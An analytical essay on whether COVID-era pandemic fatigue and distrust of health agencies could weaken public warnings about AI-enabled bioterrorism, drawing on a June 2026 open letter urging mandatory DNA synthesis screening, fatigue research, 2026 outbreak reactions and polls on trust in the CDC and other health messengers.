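# Pandemic fatigue, distrust of public health and the limits of AI-bioterror warnings

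## What AI-bioterror messages say, and the argument that they can fail

AI companies, AI safety groups and biosecurity researchers often warn that artificial intelligence could help someone make or use a biological weapon. These public warnings are called AI-bioterror messages here, and the outcome they describe is usually a pandemic. COVID-19 left some of their audience tired of hearing about disease and some angry at the officials and scientists who had told them what to do. These people may reject the new warnings because of the old ones. The new warnings may also reduce trust in the people who issue them, who will need that trust later, possibly on subjects unrelated to biology.

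### The open letter of June 2026

In June 2026 the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed an open letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders. Two think tanks, the nonpartisan Institute for Progress and the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organized the letter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). The copy on FAI's site, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), lists 68 names. The signers include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, along with executives of companies that sell synthetic DNA, prominent biologists and former national security officials. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil* and a critic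 of inflated claims about AI, also signed.

The signatories warn that AI could give bad actors the knowledge to make biological weapons from DNA ordered online. Customers send a sequence to a synthesis company and receive the physical molecule. Researchers published methods for rebuilding viruses from strands of DNA more than twenty years ago, so the signatories regard these orders as a point where a bad actor could do outsized harm. AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, and the signatories see "a real possibility" that the lack of know-how that has kept bad actors from biological weapons will become less of a barrier. They call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed."

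Their request is narrow. Sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of the machines that produce it, would have to check orders for sequences of concern and verify that the customer is legitimate. Sellers should also keep records so that investigators could trace an order the checks missed. Many of the largest sellers already do this voluntarily. The request would not bind AI companies, and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* even described the letter's main point as having nothing to do with AI.

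A July 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios describes the same danger very differently. It opens with what AI executives fear most in private, "a killer pathogen" that spreads too quickly to stop, and includes an imagined attack that ends in an outbreak harder to contain than COVID. Axios assures readers, "We're not writing this to scare you" and "This isn't a likely scenario," but closes by calling the subject "heavy, scary stuff."

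Axios reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers estimated a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and its weapons category includes chemical weapons as well as biological ones. As Axios describes the study, the column's 12 percent figure is not an estimate for the killer pathogen alone, though a hurried reader could take it for one.

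### Frame, messenger and audience

The letter and the column differ first in how they frame the subject. *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities* adopts Entman's standard definition, in which to frame is to select some aspects of "a perceived reality" and make them more salient in a text. The letter puts security and commerce first, while the column puts disease first. The letter describes a bad actor, a weak point in a supply chain and a rule to close it, and the words "pandemic" and "COVID" do not appear in its body.

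*Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes two kinds of framing that people often confuse. In equivalence framing, two versions give the same facts in different words, as when one group reads how many people a health program will save and another reads how many will die. In emphasis framing, each version presents different true facts. The letter and the column differ in emphasis, which complicates testing them, because a reader who accepts the letter and dislikes the column may be reacting to the disease frame, the attack scenario, the survey figures, or the absence of a clear request.

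The messenger is the person or body that an audience takes to be speaking, and different audiences can take a letter with 68 signatories as coming from different people. Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army who now heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, told NTI's readers that she had signed because screening is "a practical, effective solution," so those readers heard from a former defense official. Readers of the general press heard from "AI CEOs" or "tech leaders," the signatories whom headline writers picked out. Hardly anyone would have heard from a health agency, because although several signatories once held health or pandemic posts in government, none is listed as holding one now.

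*Communicating ocean and human health connections*, a review from another field, finds that the most effective messages are simple, clear, memorable and repeated often by messengers the audience trusts. Hayley Severance, who works on biological policy at NTI, similarly says that policymakers who hear the same biosecurity message from different actors can be more confident that they are not working against some group's interests. She also wants the risks to feel tangible "without employing scare tactics," although the methods she recommends include fictional disasters with simulated newscasts. It is evidently hard to make risks vivid without frightening people, even for those who try.

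The letter had at least two audiences. The organizers wanted to reach Congress. Ben Brooks, a signatory, wrote of "unusual bedfellows" and hoped to "spur progress on the Hill," according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Josh Wentzel of FAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial." The wider public mostly learned of the letter second-hand, in stronger terms. The signatories had written that barriers might erode in the future, but the headline over Quiroz-Gutierrez's article has the CEOs warning, in the present tense, that "AI is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons." Williams (2026) had a similar headline, *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* turned a claim about answering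 expert questions into a claim about training beginners. Members of the public who dismissed the warning as hype may have been reacting to a headline rather than to the letter.

### Three kinds of failure

People who say that an AI-bioterror message can fail may mean any of three things.

The message can be ignored, leaving its audience's beliefs and policy views unchanged. Something like this happened to an earlier set of warnings. Axios' *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say* (2024) recounts that funding and motivation for permanent global monitoring of biological threats faded along with concern about the pandemic.

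The fate of a bill is a poor measure of whether anyone listened to a warning, because Congress can agree with the warning and still not pass a law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) finds wide support for screening and attributes the slow progress to congressional gridlock, disputes over jurisdiction, and staff and budget cuts at the health department. A Senate screening bill was still pending in November 2026, when the White House issued a policy that covers only buyers with federal research money, as NTI reported in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

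The message can backfire, moving its audience away from the belief or policy it argues for, compared with no message at all. An average can hide backfire among part of the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 on the risk that AI could cause human extinction or disempowerment. Their median estimate of that risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered it and nobody raised it. These results only hint at what backfire would look like, because the attendees chose to come, the subject was extinction rather than bioweapons, and the surveys compared people with their own earlier answers instead of with similar people who stayed away. The experts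 who lowered their estimates must also have been few, since only 89 attendees were surveyed.

People can also believe a message at first but trust later warnings less because of it. An organization that surveyed them only that same afternoon would count the message as a success and miss the damage. To detect it, a researcher would have to give a second warning later, perhaps on another subject, and compare the responses of people who had received the first warning with those of people who had not.

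### The argument in five premises

The suspicion that COVID has spoiled the audience for AI-bioterror messages has some support among people who work on biosecurity. AEI's *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, contends that politicization threatens public trust and offers the COVID-19 response as the illustration, though its subject is the oversight of laboratory research. To get from there to a loss of belief in AI warnings takes five premises:

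1. Some audiences are tired of pandemic warnings, or distrust the people who issue them.
2. These audiences treat a warning about AI and bioweapons as another pandemic warning.
3. The warning then makes them less concerned or less supportive of safeguards, and does not merely leave them unmoved.
4. They conclude that the speaker is exaggerating for gain.
5. That conclusion lowers their belief in later AI warnings, including warnings on other subjects.

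The argument has five steps, and the share of an audience for whom all of it holds is the product of the shares that pass each step. If, to use invented numbers, 70 percent of an audience fits the first premise and 70 percent of the people who reach each later step pass it, then about 17 percent (0.7⁵), or roughly one person in six, end up trusting later AI warnings less. One in six could still matter a lot if those people belonged to one party or sat on one committee.

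A person can be sick of pandemic advice and still not connect it with the June letter, because asking DNA sellers to check their customers resembles a background check more than a mask rule. Mehta and Hopkins trace interest in screening through both the Biden and Trump administrations and attribute it largely to national security concerns that the parties share. Other messages refer to the pandemic directly. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes a possible event "as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic or potentially much worse," and on a RAND podcast, *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra says the pandemic turned her toward biosecurity. The June letter may also remind some readers of the pandemic, since its signatories praise synthetic DNA for speeding up vaccine development, which may put off a reader who resents the COVID vaccines.

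Readers who associate the warning with pandemics won't necessarily turn against it. They may just ignore it, or the memory of COVID may help the message. Mehta and Hopkins list the pandemic among the things that drew policymakers' attention to biosecurity, and they count 18 federal actions on synthesis screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The count is suggestive at best, since it includes reports and letters as well as bills, covers officials rather than the public, and spans years in which AI was also advancing quickly. Still, COVID does not seem to have turned policymakers in Washington against the subject.

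People can oppose a proposal and still think the people behind it are sincere. Quartz, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that opponents of mandatory screening argue that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance would burden small companies. Neither objection depends on anyone having exaggerated. A frightened reader might also disengage because the problem seems hopeless.

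People can also suspect self-interest behind a policy and still support it. Gizmodo suggests that OpenAI's recent policy moves "seem aimed at associating the company and its leader with responsibility," but takes for granted in the same article that an AI-made bioweapon recipe would be bad. Mehta and Hopkins favor mandatory screening while acknowledging that large synthesis companies stand to benefit from rules that smaller competitors can less easily afford.

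The fifth premise requires that people discount later warnings, across subjects and perhaps across messengers, more than they would have without the first warning. A reader who decides that AI executives play up bioweapons to look important has judged certain speakers on a certain subject. That reader would have no particular reason to discount a bank's later warning about AI-assisted fraud. Someone who never believed AI executives has no trust in them to lose, so the letter would not be the cause of that person's disbelief next year.

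If the attack never comes, people may also take the next warning less seriously, without thinking that anyone lied. Biological agents account for only 0.02 percent of past terrorist attacks, according to a medical-journal study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, so a long wait would be unsurprising even if the warning were sound.

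## Pandemic fatigue and whether it dulls new warnings

The argument's first premise combines tiredness with distrust, which are different complaints. Most research on tiredness dates from the COVID years, when governments feared that the public was giving up on the rules and researchers disagreed about whether fatigue was the reason.

### How researchers define pandemic fatigue

About half a year into the pandemic, European governments told the World Health Organization (WHO) that their populations were showing signs of fatigue and asked for guidance. The WHO Regional Office for Europe responded with *Pandemic fatigue* (2020), which defines the condition as "demotivation to follow recommended protective behaviours" that emerges gradually and depends on people's emotions, experiences and perceptions. The report describes this as a natural reaction to a long crisis. People get used to a virus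 and fear it less, even when infections are rising, while the burden of lockdowns and other restrictions grows. They also want their freedom back more strongly the longer the rules last.

In the WHO account, the signs of fatigue are that people follow the rules less, make less effort to stay informed and see COVID as less of a risk. All of these can have other causes. A person might stop following a rule because officials keep changing it, or see less risk because the risk has fallen. Defining fatigue as falling compliance also makes it circular to ask whether fatigue causes compliance to fall. Other researchers have used the term more loosely still. *Expressions of pandemic fatigue on digital platforms* describes one line of work that measured fatigue by declining use of protective measures, and another that asked health workers in the Philippines about worry, distress and headaches.

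The Pandemic Fatigue Scale, published in 2023, was meant to fix this by defining fatigue as a feeling. It describes a gradually growing weariness with health advice, including advice to keep informed, and a loss of motivation to follow it. By this definition, someone who kept his distance for weeks, wore himself out and then stopped has pandemic fatigue, but someone who ignores distancing rules because he thinks distancing is useless does not.

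The scale has six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three measure tiredness of information, such as "I am sick of hearing about COVID-19." The other three measure tiredness of protective behavior, such as "I am losing my spirit to fight against COVID-19." People who scored high on one half tended to score high on the other, with correlations of 0.69 in Denmark and 0.78 in Germany, but a two-part model fitted the answers much better than a one-part model.

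People who warn about AI-bioterror want the public's attention and sometimes its political support, but they don't ask anyone to wear a mask or stay home. Tiredness of information is therefore the half of the scale that could directly dull their warnings. The scale can only suggest whether it does, because all six statements mention COVID-19, and a person can be sick of hearing about COVID without being sick of hearing about other diseases or about AI.

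### What the surveys and the experiment found

The researchers used the scale in repeated surveys of a total of 34,582 Danes and Germans between October 2020 and September 2021. Fatigue rose in both countries until March 2021. It then leveled off for a while in Germany, and by September it had fallen in both. It started falling soon after the pandemic slowed, so it is risky to assume that people who were exhausted in early 2021 are still exhausted five years later. The researchers leave open the possibility that fatigue builds up from one wave of infection to the next.

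People who were more fatigued said they followed the advice less. The link was strongest for keeping informed, where people one standard deviation above average in fatigue scored about half a standard deviation lower. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation for physical distancing, and for masks it was 0.10 standard deviations in Denmark and 0.17 in Germany. The result for keeping informed is less impressive than it looks, because saying you are sick of hearing about COVID is nearly the same as saying you don't follow the news about it.

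In a smaller Danish panel, with 341 to 438 respondents per round, the researchers could compare each person's answers over time. When people's fatigue rose, they followed the news slightly less and washed their hands slightly less often, but their distancing and mask wearing did not clearly change. Most of the link between fatigue and adherence therefore came from differences between people, which could have a common cause. Low trust in institutions is an obvious candidate, because it was more closely associated with fatigue than any other trait or attitude in the surveys. The link weakened when the researchers accounted for trust and other factors, and in some panel analyses it was no longer statistically significant.

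Fatigued people felt less threatened by the virus itself but worried more about consequences such as losing a loved one or going through a recession, so they had not necessarily stopped caring.

To test cause and effect, the researchers ran an online experiment with 1,584 Americans. One group wrote about things that had recently discouraged them from following COVID advice and staying informed, another wrote about things that had encouraged them, and a control group wrote about ordinary events. The discouraged group scored 3.55 on the fatigue scale, compared with 3.29 for the control group and 3.08 for the encouraged group. Their intentions to follow the advice over the next two weeks were also weaker, averaging 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.86 in the control group. Writing about encouraging things did not raise intentions detectably above the control group's.

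This shows that reminding people why they feel discouraged can slightly weaken their intention to follow the advice. It provides less evidence about exhaustion, which the researchers did not try to induce because they doubted a short writing task could change it. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, though the researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result. The discouraged group still mostly intended to follow the advice, and nobody in the experiment saw a warning about a new danger.

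### The case that fatigue was overstated

In *Pandemic fatigue?*, a BMJ opinion piece from January 2021 that was not peer reviewed, the psychologists Reicher and Drury argued that officials had misunderstood what was happening in Britain. Both took part in a group advising the British government on behavior. They reported that about 90 percent or more of people followed the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time, and that 85 percent supported the lockdown that had just begun. In their view, people overestimated rule-breaking because the news covers house parties but not families watching television.

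The exception was self-isolation, which only about 18 percent of infected people and their contacts carried out. Isolating requires an income, enough space and someone to do the shopping. During the first lockdown, the most deprived people were just as motivated to self-isolate as the most affluent, but three times less likely to do it. Reicher and Drury concluded that the problem was "practicality, not psychology." They put adherence as high as 95 percent in New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms, food and pet care. That figure deserves some caution because it rests partly on a personal communication from an adviser to the mayor.

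They also had a political complaint. People invoked fatigue to delay restrictions in March 2020 and again that October, and to loosen the rules for Christmas in December. Blaming tired citizens also drew attention away from the government's failure to support those who needed to isolate.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a person can be exhausted and still wear a mask. Reicher and Drury wrote mainly about behavior, while the scale measures feelings. The Danish and German surveys are good evidence that people felt fatigued, and the modest links with behavior fit the view that fatigue was seldom the main reason for breaking rules. Reicher and Drury's article appeared about two months before fatigue peaked in those surveys, so it cannot show what happened in Britain later that spring.

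Their practical explanation does not apply well to AI-bioterror warnings. Nobody needs a spare room or sick pay to take in a warning about DNA orders, so a lack of means would rarely explain why someone ignored it. That makes psychological explanations more plausible, though fatigue is only one of them.

### From fatigue to political discontent

Fatigue could also matter indirectly, by turning people against the authorities who made the rules. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, using surveys from seven European countries and the United States in 2020 and 2021. According to the summary in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, fatigue rose over time, with stricter policies, and when the pandemic became less severe. This seems at odds with the Danish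 and German results, where fatigue fell as the pandemic slowed. Perhaps people resent strict rules most when the danger seems to have passed, and recover once the rules are lifted.

Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States* reports that fatigue led broad segments of the public to support protests and worry about their own political rights, and that loneliness contributed heavily to both fatigue and mistrust. Michael Bang Petersen, one of the researchers, thinks the findings could improve how governments handle other crises, such as those over energy and climate. If he is right, resentment from one crisis may affect how people receive instructions in another, though the surveys did not test this directly.

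*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* reports similar changes within individuals in four Western democracies. As people felt more burdened by COVID and more adrift, they became less satisfied with their political system and more ready to believe and share misinformation. But they did not turn against one another, and support for democracy itself held up. Comparing people with themselves over time rules out fixed differences such as personality as an explanation, but losing a job, for example, could still make someone feel both burdened and angry at the government.

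These studies suggest how pandemic fatigue could leave behind distrust that lasts after the fatigue has passed. Someone whom the rules exhausted in 2021 may have recovered years ago but still think badly of the people who imposed them. A survey in 2026 would then find distrust but hardly any fatigue, even though the distrust began with fatigue.

### Telling fatigue apart from its neighbors

Four people might scroll past the same headline about AI and bioweapons for different reasons. The first followed COVID news and rules for two years, and anything that sounds like a pandemic now makes her tired. The second gets so many alerts about storms, scams and data breaches that he has stopped reading alerts of any kind. The third thinks the people quoted are lying. The fourth believes them about the technology but thinks an attack is very unlikely.

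Only the first reader has pandemic fatigue. The second, the man who ignores all alerts, has warning fatigue, which means that people respond less to warnings after receiving many of them. It can develop even if every warning was accurate, unlike the effect of past false alarms. The third reader's problem is distrust, and the fourth's is low perceived risk. A communicator who sees only that all four scrolled past cannot tell which remedy to try. Fewer and clearer alerts might bring back the second reader but would do nothing for the third, who needs to hear from someone else. Better evidence about the danger might persuade the fourth, but the first would be too tired to read it.

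Writers on COVID often failed to distinguish these reactions. The BMJ's *The public aren’t complacent, they’re confused* (2021) blamed the British government for "alert fatigue" and denied that people had become complacent. The distinction matters because a complacent public might need a stronger warning, while a confused one might need fewer announcements. The WHO Regional Office for Europe likewise suggested that "less may be more" when the public already had too much information, and urged governments not to scare or threaten people.

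The same WHO document counts lower risk perception as a sign of fatigue, but fatigue can occur without it. A footnote cites Australian research on climate change titled "Increasing belief but issue fatigue." As the title indicates, people can become more convinced of a problem while growing tired of the issue.

A man who refuses to wear a mask but dreads an engineered virus looks like a case of pandemic fatigue if judged only by his behavior. Under the later definition, whether he is one depends on why he refuses. If he wore a mask for a year and gave up in exhaustion, he was fatigued. If he never thought masks worked, he saw no point in them, and if he thinks health officials lied about them, he distrusts those officials. His dread of an engineered virus shows that he does not regard dangerous diseases as a thing of the past.

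None of these histories gives a man who refused masks a reason to reject the open letter of June 2026, which doesn't require him to do anything. He might well support it, particularly if he hears about it from a former Army secretary. If he refused masks out of distrust, a health agency would have a harder time persuading him with the same message. The number of people who refused masks is therefore a poor estimate of how many will dismiss an AI-bioterror message.

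### The outbreaks of 2026

Two outbreaks in the spring of 2026 tested how Americans respond to new disease warnings after COVID. One, caused by the Andes strain of hantavirus, began on the MV Hondius, a cruise ship sailing from southern Argentina, and killed three passengers. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but this strain can pass from person to person. The other was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that spread to Uganda and by July had caused more than 2,000 cases and 750 deaths. Health officials said both outbreaks posed a low risk to the American public.

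Press reports emphasized alarm. NPR's *COVID is shaping Americans' reaction to Ebola and hantavirus* (2026) described fearful questions on Reddit and a rise in Google searches containing the word "pandemic." Chandra Harvey, who had made a popular joke video about a possible new pandemic, told NPR, "We're all dealing with PTSD from COVID." Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at Johns Hopkins, said the memory of COVID leads Americans to lump outbreaks together and overlook differences in how diseases spread.

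The Public Health Communications Collaborative, which monitors health rumors for American health communicators, noticed weariness instead. Its *Online posts express post-pandemic “fatigue” over reports of viral outbreaks* says that some commenters were tired of outbreak reports, but that many of them expected a new pandemic. Harvey similarly said that two outbreaks at once were "too much" and that any news about a virus was "just scary." People can evidently be weary and afraid at the same time, so a post expressing fatigue is weak evidence that its author has stopped worrying.

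Neither source can show how common these reactions were. Frightened or exasperated people are more likely to post than unconcerned people, and social media companies promote posts that provoke a reaction. *Something deeper than hantavirus*, from epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina's popular newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, describes "spiraling" on social media during the hantavirus outbreak. Yet in the newsletter's weekly survey, only 20 percent were concerned and 60 percent were just curious. People who answer a health newsletter's survey probably follow disease news more closely than most, and even they were fairly calm. Jetelina nevertheless interprets the wider reaction as a sign that the trauma of COVID has not healed.

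Opinion polls also found that moderate concern was more common than panic. In a mid-May poll of 802 registered voters in Utah, reported in KSL's *Poll*, 17 percent were very concerned about the hantavirus outbreak, 39 percent were somewhat concerned, and 17 percent were not concerned at all. Seventy percent of city residents were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 43 percent of rural residents. Nationally, Ipsos' *More people feel threatened by hantavirus than COVID* found that 56 percent of Americans considered hantavirus a low threat. These results are compatible, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider a low threat.

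Ipsos also found that 68 percent of respondents considered COVID a low threat. Respondents took hantavirus, an unfamiliar virus from a distant ship, more seriously than the disease that had killed over a million Americans. If tiredness of COVID had spread to every infectious disease, they should have been just as unconcerned about hantavirus. Ipsos suggests several explanations, including that hantavirus was new in the headlines and that people remembered how COVID began.

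KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 1,321 adults at the end of June. Thirty-eight percent said the government was not doing enough to prevent an Ebola outbreak in the United States, 23 percent said it was doing enough, and 39 percent were not sure. KFF did not ask how worried people were, so the unsure group could include people who had stopped paying attention as well as people who knew too little about a distant outbreak to judge.

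A pollster could easily mistake politics for a lasting effect of COVID in the answers to KFF's question on preparedness. Forty percent of adults said the government was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, up from 26 percent in January 2025. Among Democrats the share rose by 40 points, to 67 percent, while Republicans became more likely to say the country was better prepared. COVID was over well before either poll, but between them a new administration took office and cut health programs. Before COVID, too, views of the government's ability to respond depended on which party was in power. Gallup noted in 2014 that Republicans had been more confident than Democrats in 2005, when a Republican was president.

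Many Americans also supported action against a foreign outbreak. The Rockefeller Foundation's *As Ebola Surges, 3 in 4 Americans Back Restoring U.S. Aid* (2026) describes a June poll of more than 2,000 adults in which 75 percent wanted the United States to restore disease prevention aid to contain Ebola, as did 52 percent of Trump supporters. The foundation favors such aid and its charity commissioned the poll, so the poll may overstate support. Still, restoring aid, like screening DNA orders, would not require people to change their daily lives.

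It is harder to say how much of this was caused by COVID. In 2014, Gallup found that only 12 percent of Americans thought Ebola would not reach the country, though most of the rest expected a minor outbreak. YouGov (2019) found that 39 percent considered Ebola a severe threat to public health abroad. Americans were taking foreign diseases seriously before COVID, but the 2026 polls used different questions, so they cannot show whether concern has since risen or fallen. A YouGov survey reported in Mahoning Matters' *How likely is a new pandemic in the future?* (2025) does show that disbelief is uncommon, with 69 percent expecting a widespread outbreak of a new disease within ten years.

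The evidence suggests a divided public, with many people moderately concerned, smaller groups very worried or indifferent, and some both weary and afraid. The polls are hard to reconcile with general numbness, and the panic that reporters found online was not typical either. The first half of premise 1 is therefore true in the limited sense that some Americans are tired of outbreak warnings. These polls did not measure how many, so the 70 percent used earlier as an illustration would be hard to defend for tiredness alone. Tired people may also still fear a new disease and so be open to a warning about one. If a large audience does fit premise 1, distrust is probably a bigger reason than fatigue.

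## Distrust of health agencies and which messengers it affects

Polls from 2026 put the share of Americans who trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, between 47 and 61 percent. The CDC did not issue the June 2026 open letter warning about AI and bioweapons, and people who have stopped believing the agency may still believe a biologist or a former Army secretary.

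### What people mean by trust

Trust in a messenger can rest on competence, honesty or shared values, and people can credit a messenger with one of these but not another. In a 2024 survey that Tyson and Kennedy reported for Pew Research Center, 89 percent of Americans considered research scientists intelligent, but 47 percent said that scientists feel superior to others. Similarly, a reader might accept that an AI executive understands the technology but doubt that he is honest about it.

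Federal health agencies score poorly on competence, honesty and shared values. In January 2026, KFF found that 46 percent of adults had at least some confidence in the agencies to ensure that vaccines are safe and effective, which is mostly a matter of competence. On two questions closer to honesty, 38 percent had at least some confidence in them to base decisions on science instead of officials' personal views, and 34 percent to act without outside interference. On shared values, a spring 2026 poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, which funds public health work, found that 35 percent thought the agencies had represented the interests of people like them.

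During COVID, people who doubted the CDC were more likely to question its independence than its results. *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2022 survey that gave 4,208 adults lists of possible reasons for their views. Among those with less than "a great deal" of trust in the CDC's information about COVID, 74 percent chose political influence as a major reason, 73 percent conflicting recommendations and 60 percent private-sector influence. Only 35 percent said the CDC had done too little to stop the virus. People who objected to corporate influence on the CDC seem unlikely to prefer hearing about disease from the head of an AI company.

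A lack of trust is also different from distrust. Someone who has never heard of a biosecurity group does not trust it, but has no reason to expect it to lie. Pollsters often hide this difference by reporting only the share of people who trust an agency. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026), the full report on the spring poll, 12 percent trusted the CDC's recommendations a great deal, 38 percent somewhat, 33 percent not very much and 17 percent not at all. Half the public therefore lacked trust, but the clearest distrust was in the last group, which had grown from 7 percent a year earlier.

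SteelFisher and colleagues found that the two groups also gave different reasons for their distrust in 2022. Among people who somewhat trusted the CDC, the only complaints shared by a majority were political influence and conflicting advice. Among those with no trust in it, 76 percent also said its restrictions had gone too far, and 57 percent said they did not trust the government generally. Clearer and more consistent advice might win back some of the first group, but it would do little for people whose complaint is with government itself.

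People can also trust an agency's advice without feeling positive about the agency. In *A View from 100 Days* (2025), the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's predecessor to *One Year In*, 65 percent felt mostly positive toward the CDC. That spring, 77 percent trusted its recommendations, so at least 12 percent trusted them without feeling mostly positive toward the agency.

### Two accounts of trust in the CDC

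KFF's polls show a long decline in trust in the CDC. According to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025), 85 percent of adults, including 90 percent of Republicans, trusted the agency's information at the start of the pandemic. By September 2023, only 40 percent of Republicans did, compared with 88 percent of Democrats. Trust among Democrats then fell too, to 64 percent in September 2025 and 55 percent in January 2026. In January 2026, 46 percent of independents, 43 percent of Republicans and 47 percent of adults overall trusted the agency.

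In the Harvard polls, trust held roughly steady for three years and then dropped suddenly. It was 74 percent in February 2022, 77 percent in July 2023, 78 percent that November, 77 percent in March 2025 and 50 percent by spring 2026. In that last year, trust fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 percent among independents, while it rose slightly among Republicans, from 63 to 67 percent.

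The starting dates explain part of the disagreement. KFF found that trust fell between 2020 and 2022, especially among Republicans, and a series that starts in February 2022 would miss much of that fall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania also began polling late, in April 2021. The party gap was already wide by then, and from that month until September 2024, 87 to 94 percent of Democrats and 50 to 66 percent of Republicans had confidence in the CDC and two other federal health agencies.

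Part of the drop from 85 to 47 percent may also come from a change in the question. KFF asked about the coronavirus in 2020 and about vaccines in 2026, by which time vaccines had become much more divisive. Hamel and Kearney (2026) caution, in a chart in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust*, that the wording changes over time. When KFF asked whether people trusted the CDC to make the right recommendations on health in general, 66 percent did in June 2023 and 61 percent did in January 2025.

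Those figures are still well below Harvard's, although Harvard also asked about health recommendations. The answer options may explain the gap. KFF counts people who trust the CDC "a great deal" or "a fair amount," while Harvard counts "a great deal" or "somewhat," and a lukewarm respondent may find "somewhat" easier to choose.

The results by party are harder to reconcile. In early 2026 Democrats were 12 points more trusting than Republicans in KFF's poll and 33 points less trusting in Harvard's, though the polls were about two months apart and their overall figures were nearly the same. KFF asked about vaccines, which may have lowered the Republican share, but that cannot be the whole explanation. KFF's polling dashboard, last updated in July 2026, shows similar shares of both parties trusting the CDC for health information generally.

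The order of the questions may have mattered more. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg center, told PBS that Harvard's pollsters asked about the CDC after two explicitly political questions, which referred to the periods before and during the Trump administration. She thinks this made partisan answers more likely (Grabenstein, 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*). The word "recommendations" may also remind people of the officials now making them, while "information" may remind them of the agency's scientists. Harvard's 34 percent may therefore understate how many Democrats would believe the CDC in a less political context. Trust among Democrats has clearly declined, though, because Annenberg's figure for them also fell, to between 65 and 70 percent by August 2025.

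Republicans lost much of their trust in the CDC during the COVID emergency, from 2020 to 2023. Democrats trusted the agency throughout it and lost trust after Donald Trump returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, health secretary. In a March 2025 poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 76 percent of Democrats said the new leaders would make them trust health recommendations less, while 57 percent of Republicans expected to gain trust. The Democrats' prediction came true more fully than the Republicans'.

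Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, told Scientific American that trust began to decline before the current administration. KFF's figures support him, but the earlier decline was among Republicans and does not explain the later one among Democrats. SteelFisher, who led the Harvard poll, told Grabenstein that blaming only one party would be a mistake because there was "lots of politics at play" during COVID. Brian Castrucci, president of the de Beaumont Foundation, wonders whether Republican trust will drop if a Democrat takes over the White House. If it does, communicators who still rely on the 2026 party figures would prepare for the wrong audience.

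### Doctors, scientists and local health departments

The CDC's troubles do not extend equally to everyone who talks about health. In February 2026 Annenberg's pollsters asked 1,650 adults how confident they were that various people and organizations provide trustworthy information about public health. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) gives these results:

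| Messenger | Somewhat or very confident |
|---|---|
| Respondent's own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider | 86% |
| American Heart Association | 82% |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | 77% |
| American Medical Association | 73% |
| Career scientists at federal health agencies | 67% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 62% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 62% |
| CDC | 60% |
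| Anthony Fauci, when he was in office | 54% |
| Leaders of federal health agencies | 43% |
| Mehmet Oz, head of Medicare and Medicaid | 42% |
| Robert F. Kennedy Jr., health secretary | 38% |

The public viewed the agencies' scientists very differently from the people who run the agencies, so a communicator who asks only about "the CDC" gets an average of the two opinions. In Annenberg's topline results, a third of respondents lacked confidence in the career scientists, but only 9 percent said they were "not at all" confident.

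Thirty-four percent of respondents said they would be more likely to accept the American Medical Association's advice if it differed from the CDC's on a vaccine's safety, while 15 percent would be more likely to accept the CDC's. Another 34 percent were not sure, and 17 percent would accept neither. Using a doctors' group as the messenger instead of the CDC would thus help with some people, but not with the sixth of the public who reject both.

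Public trust in state and local health departments falls between trust in doctors and trust in the CDC. In Harvard's spring poll, 66 percent trusted their state department and 70 percent their local one. These shares were down from 80 and 82 percent a year earlier but still well above the CDC's 50 percent.

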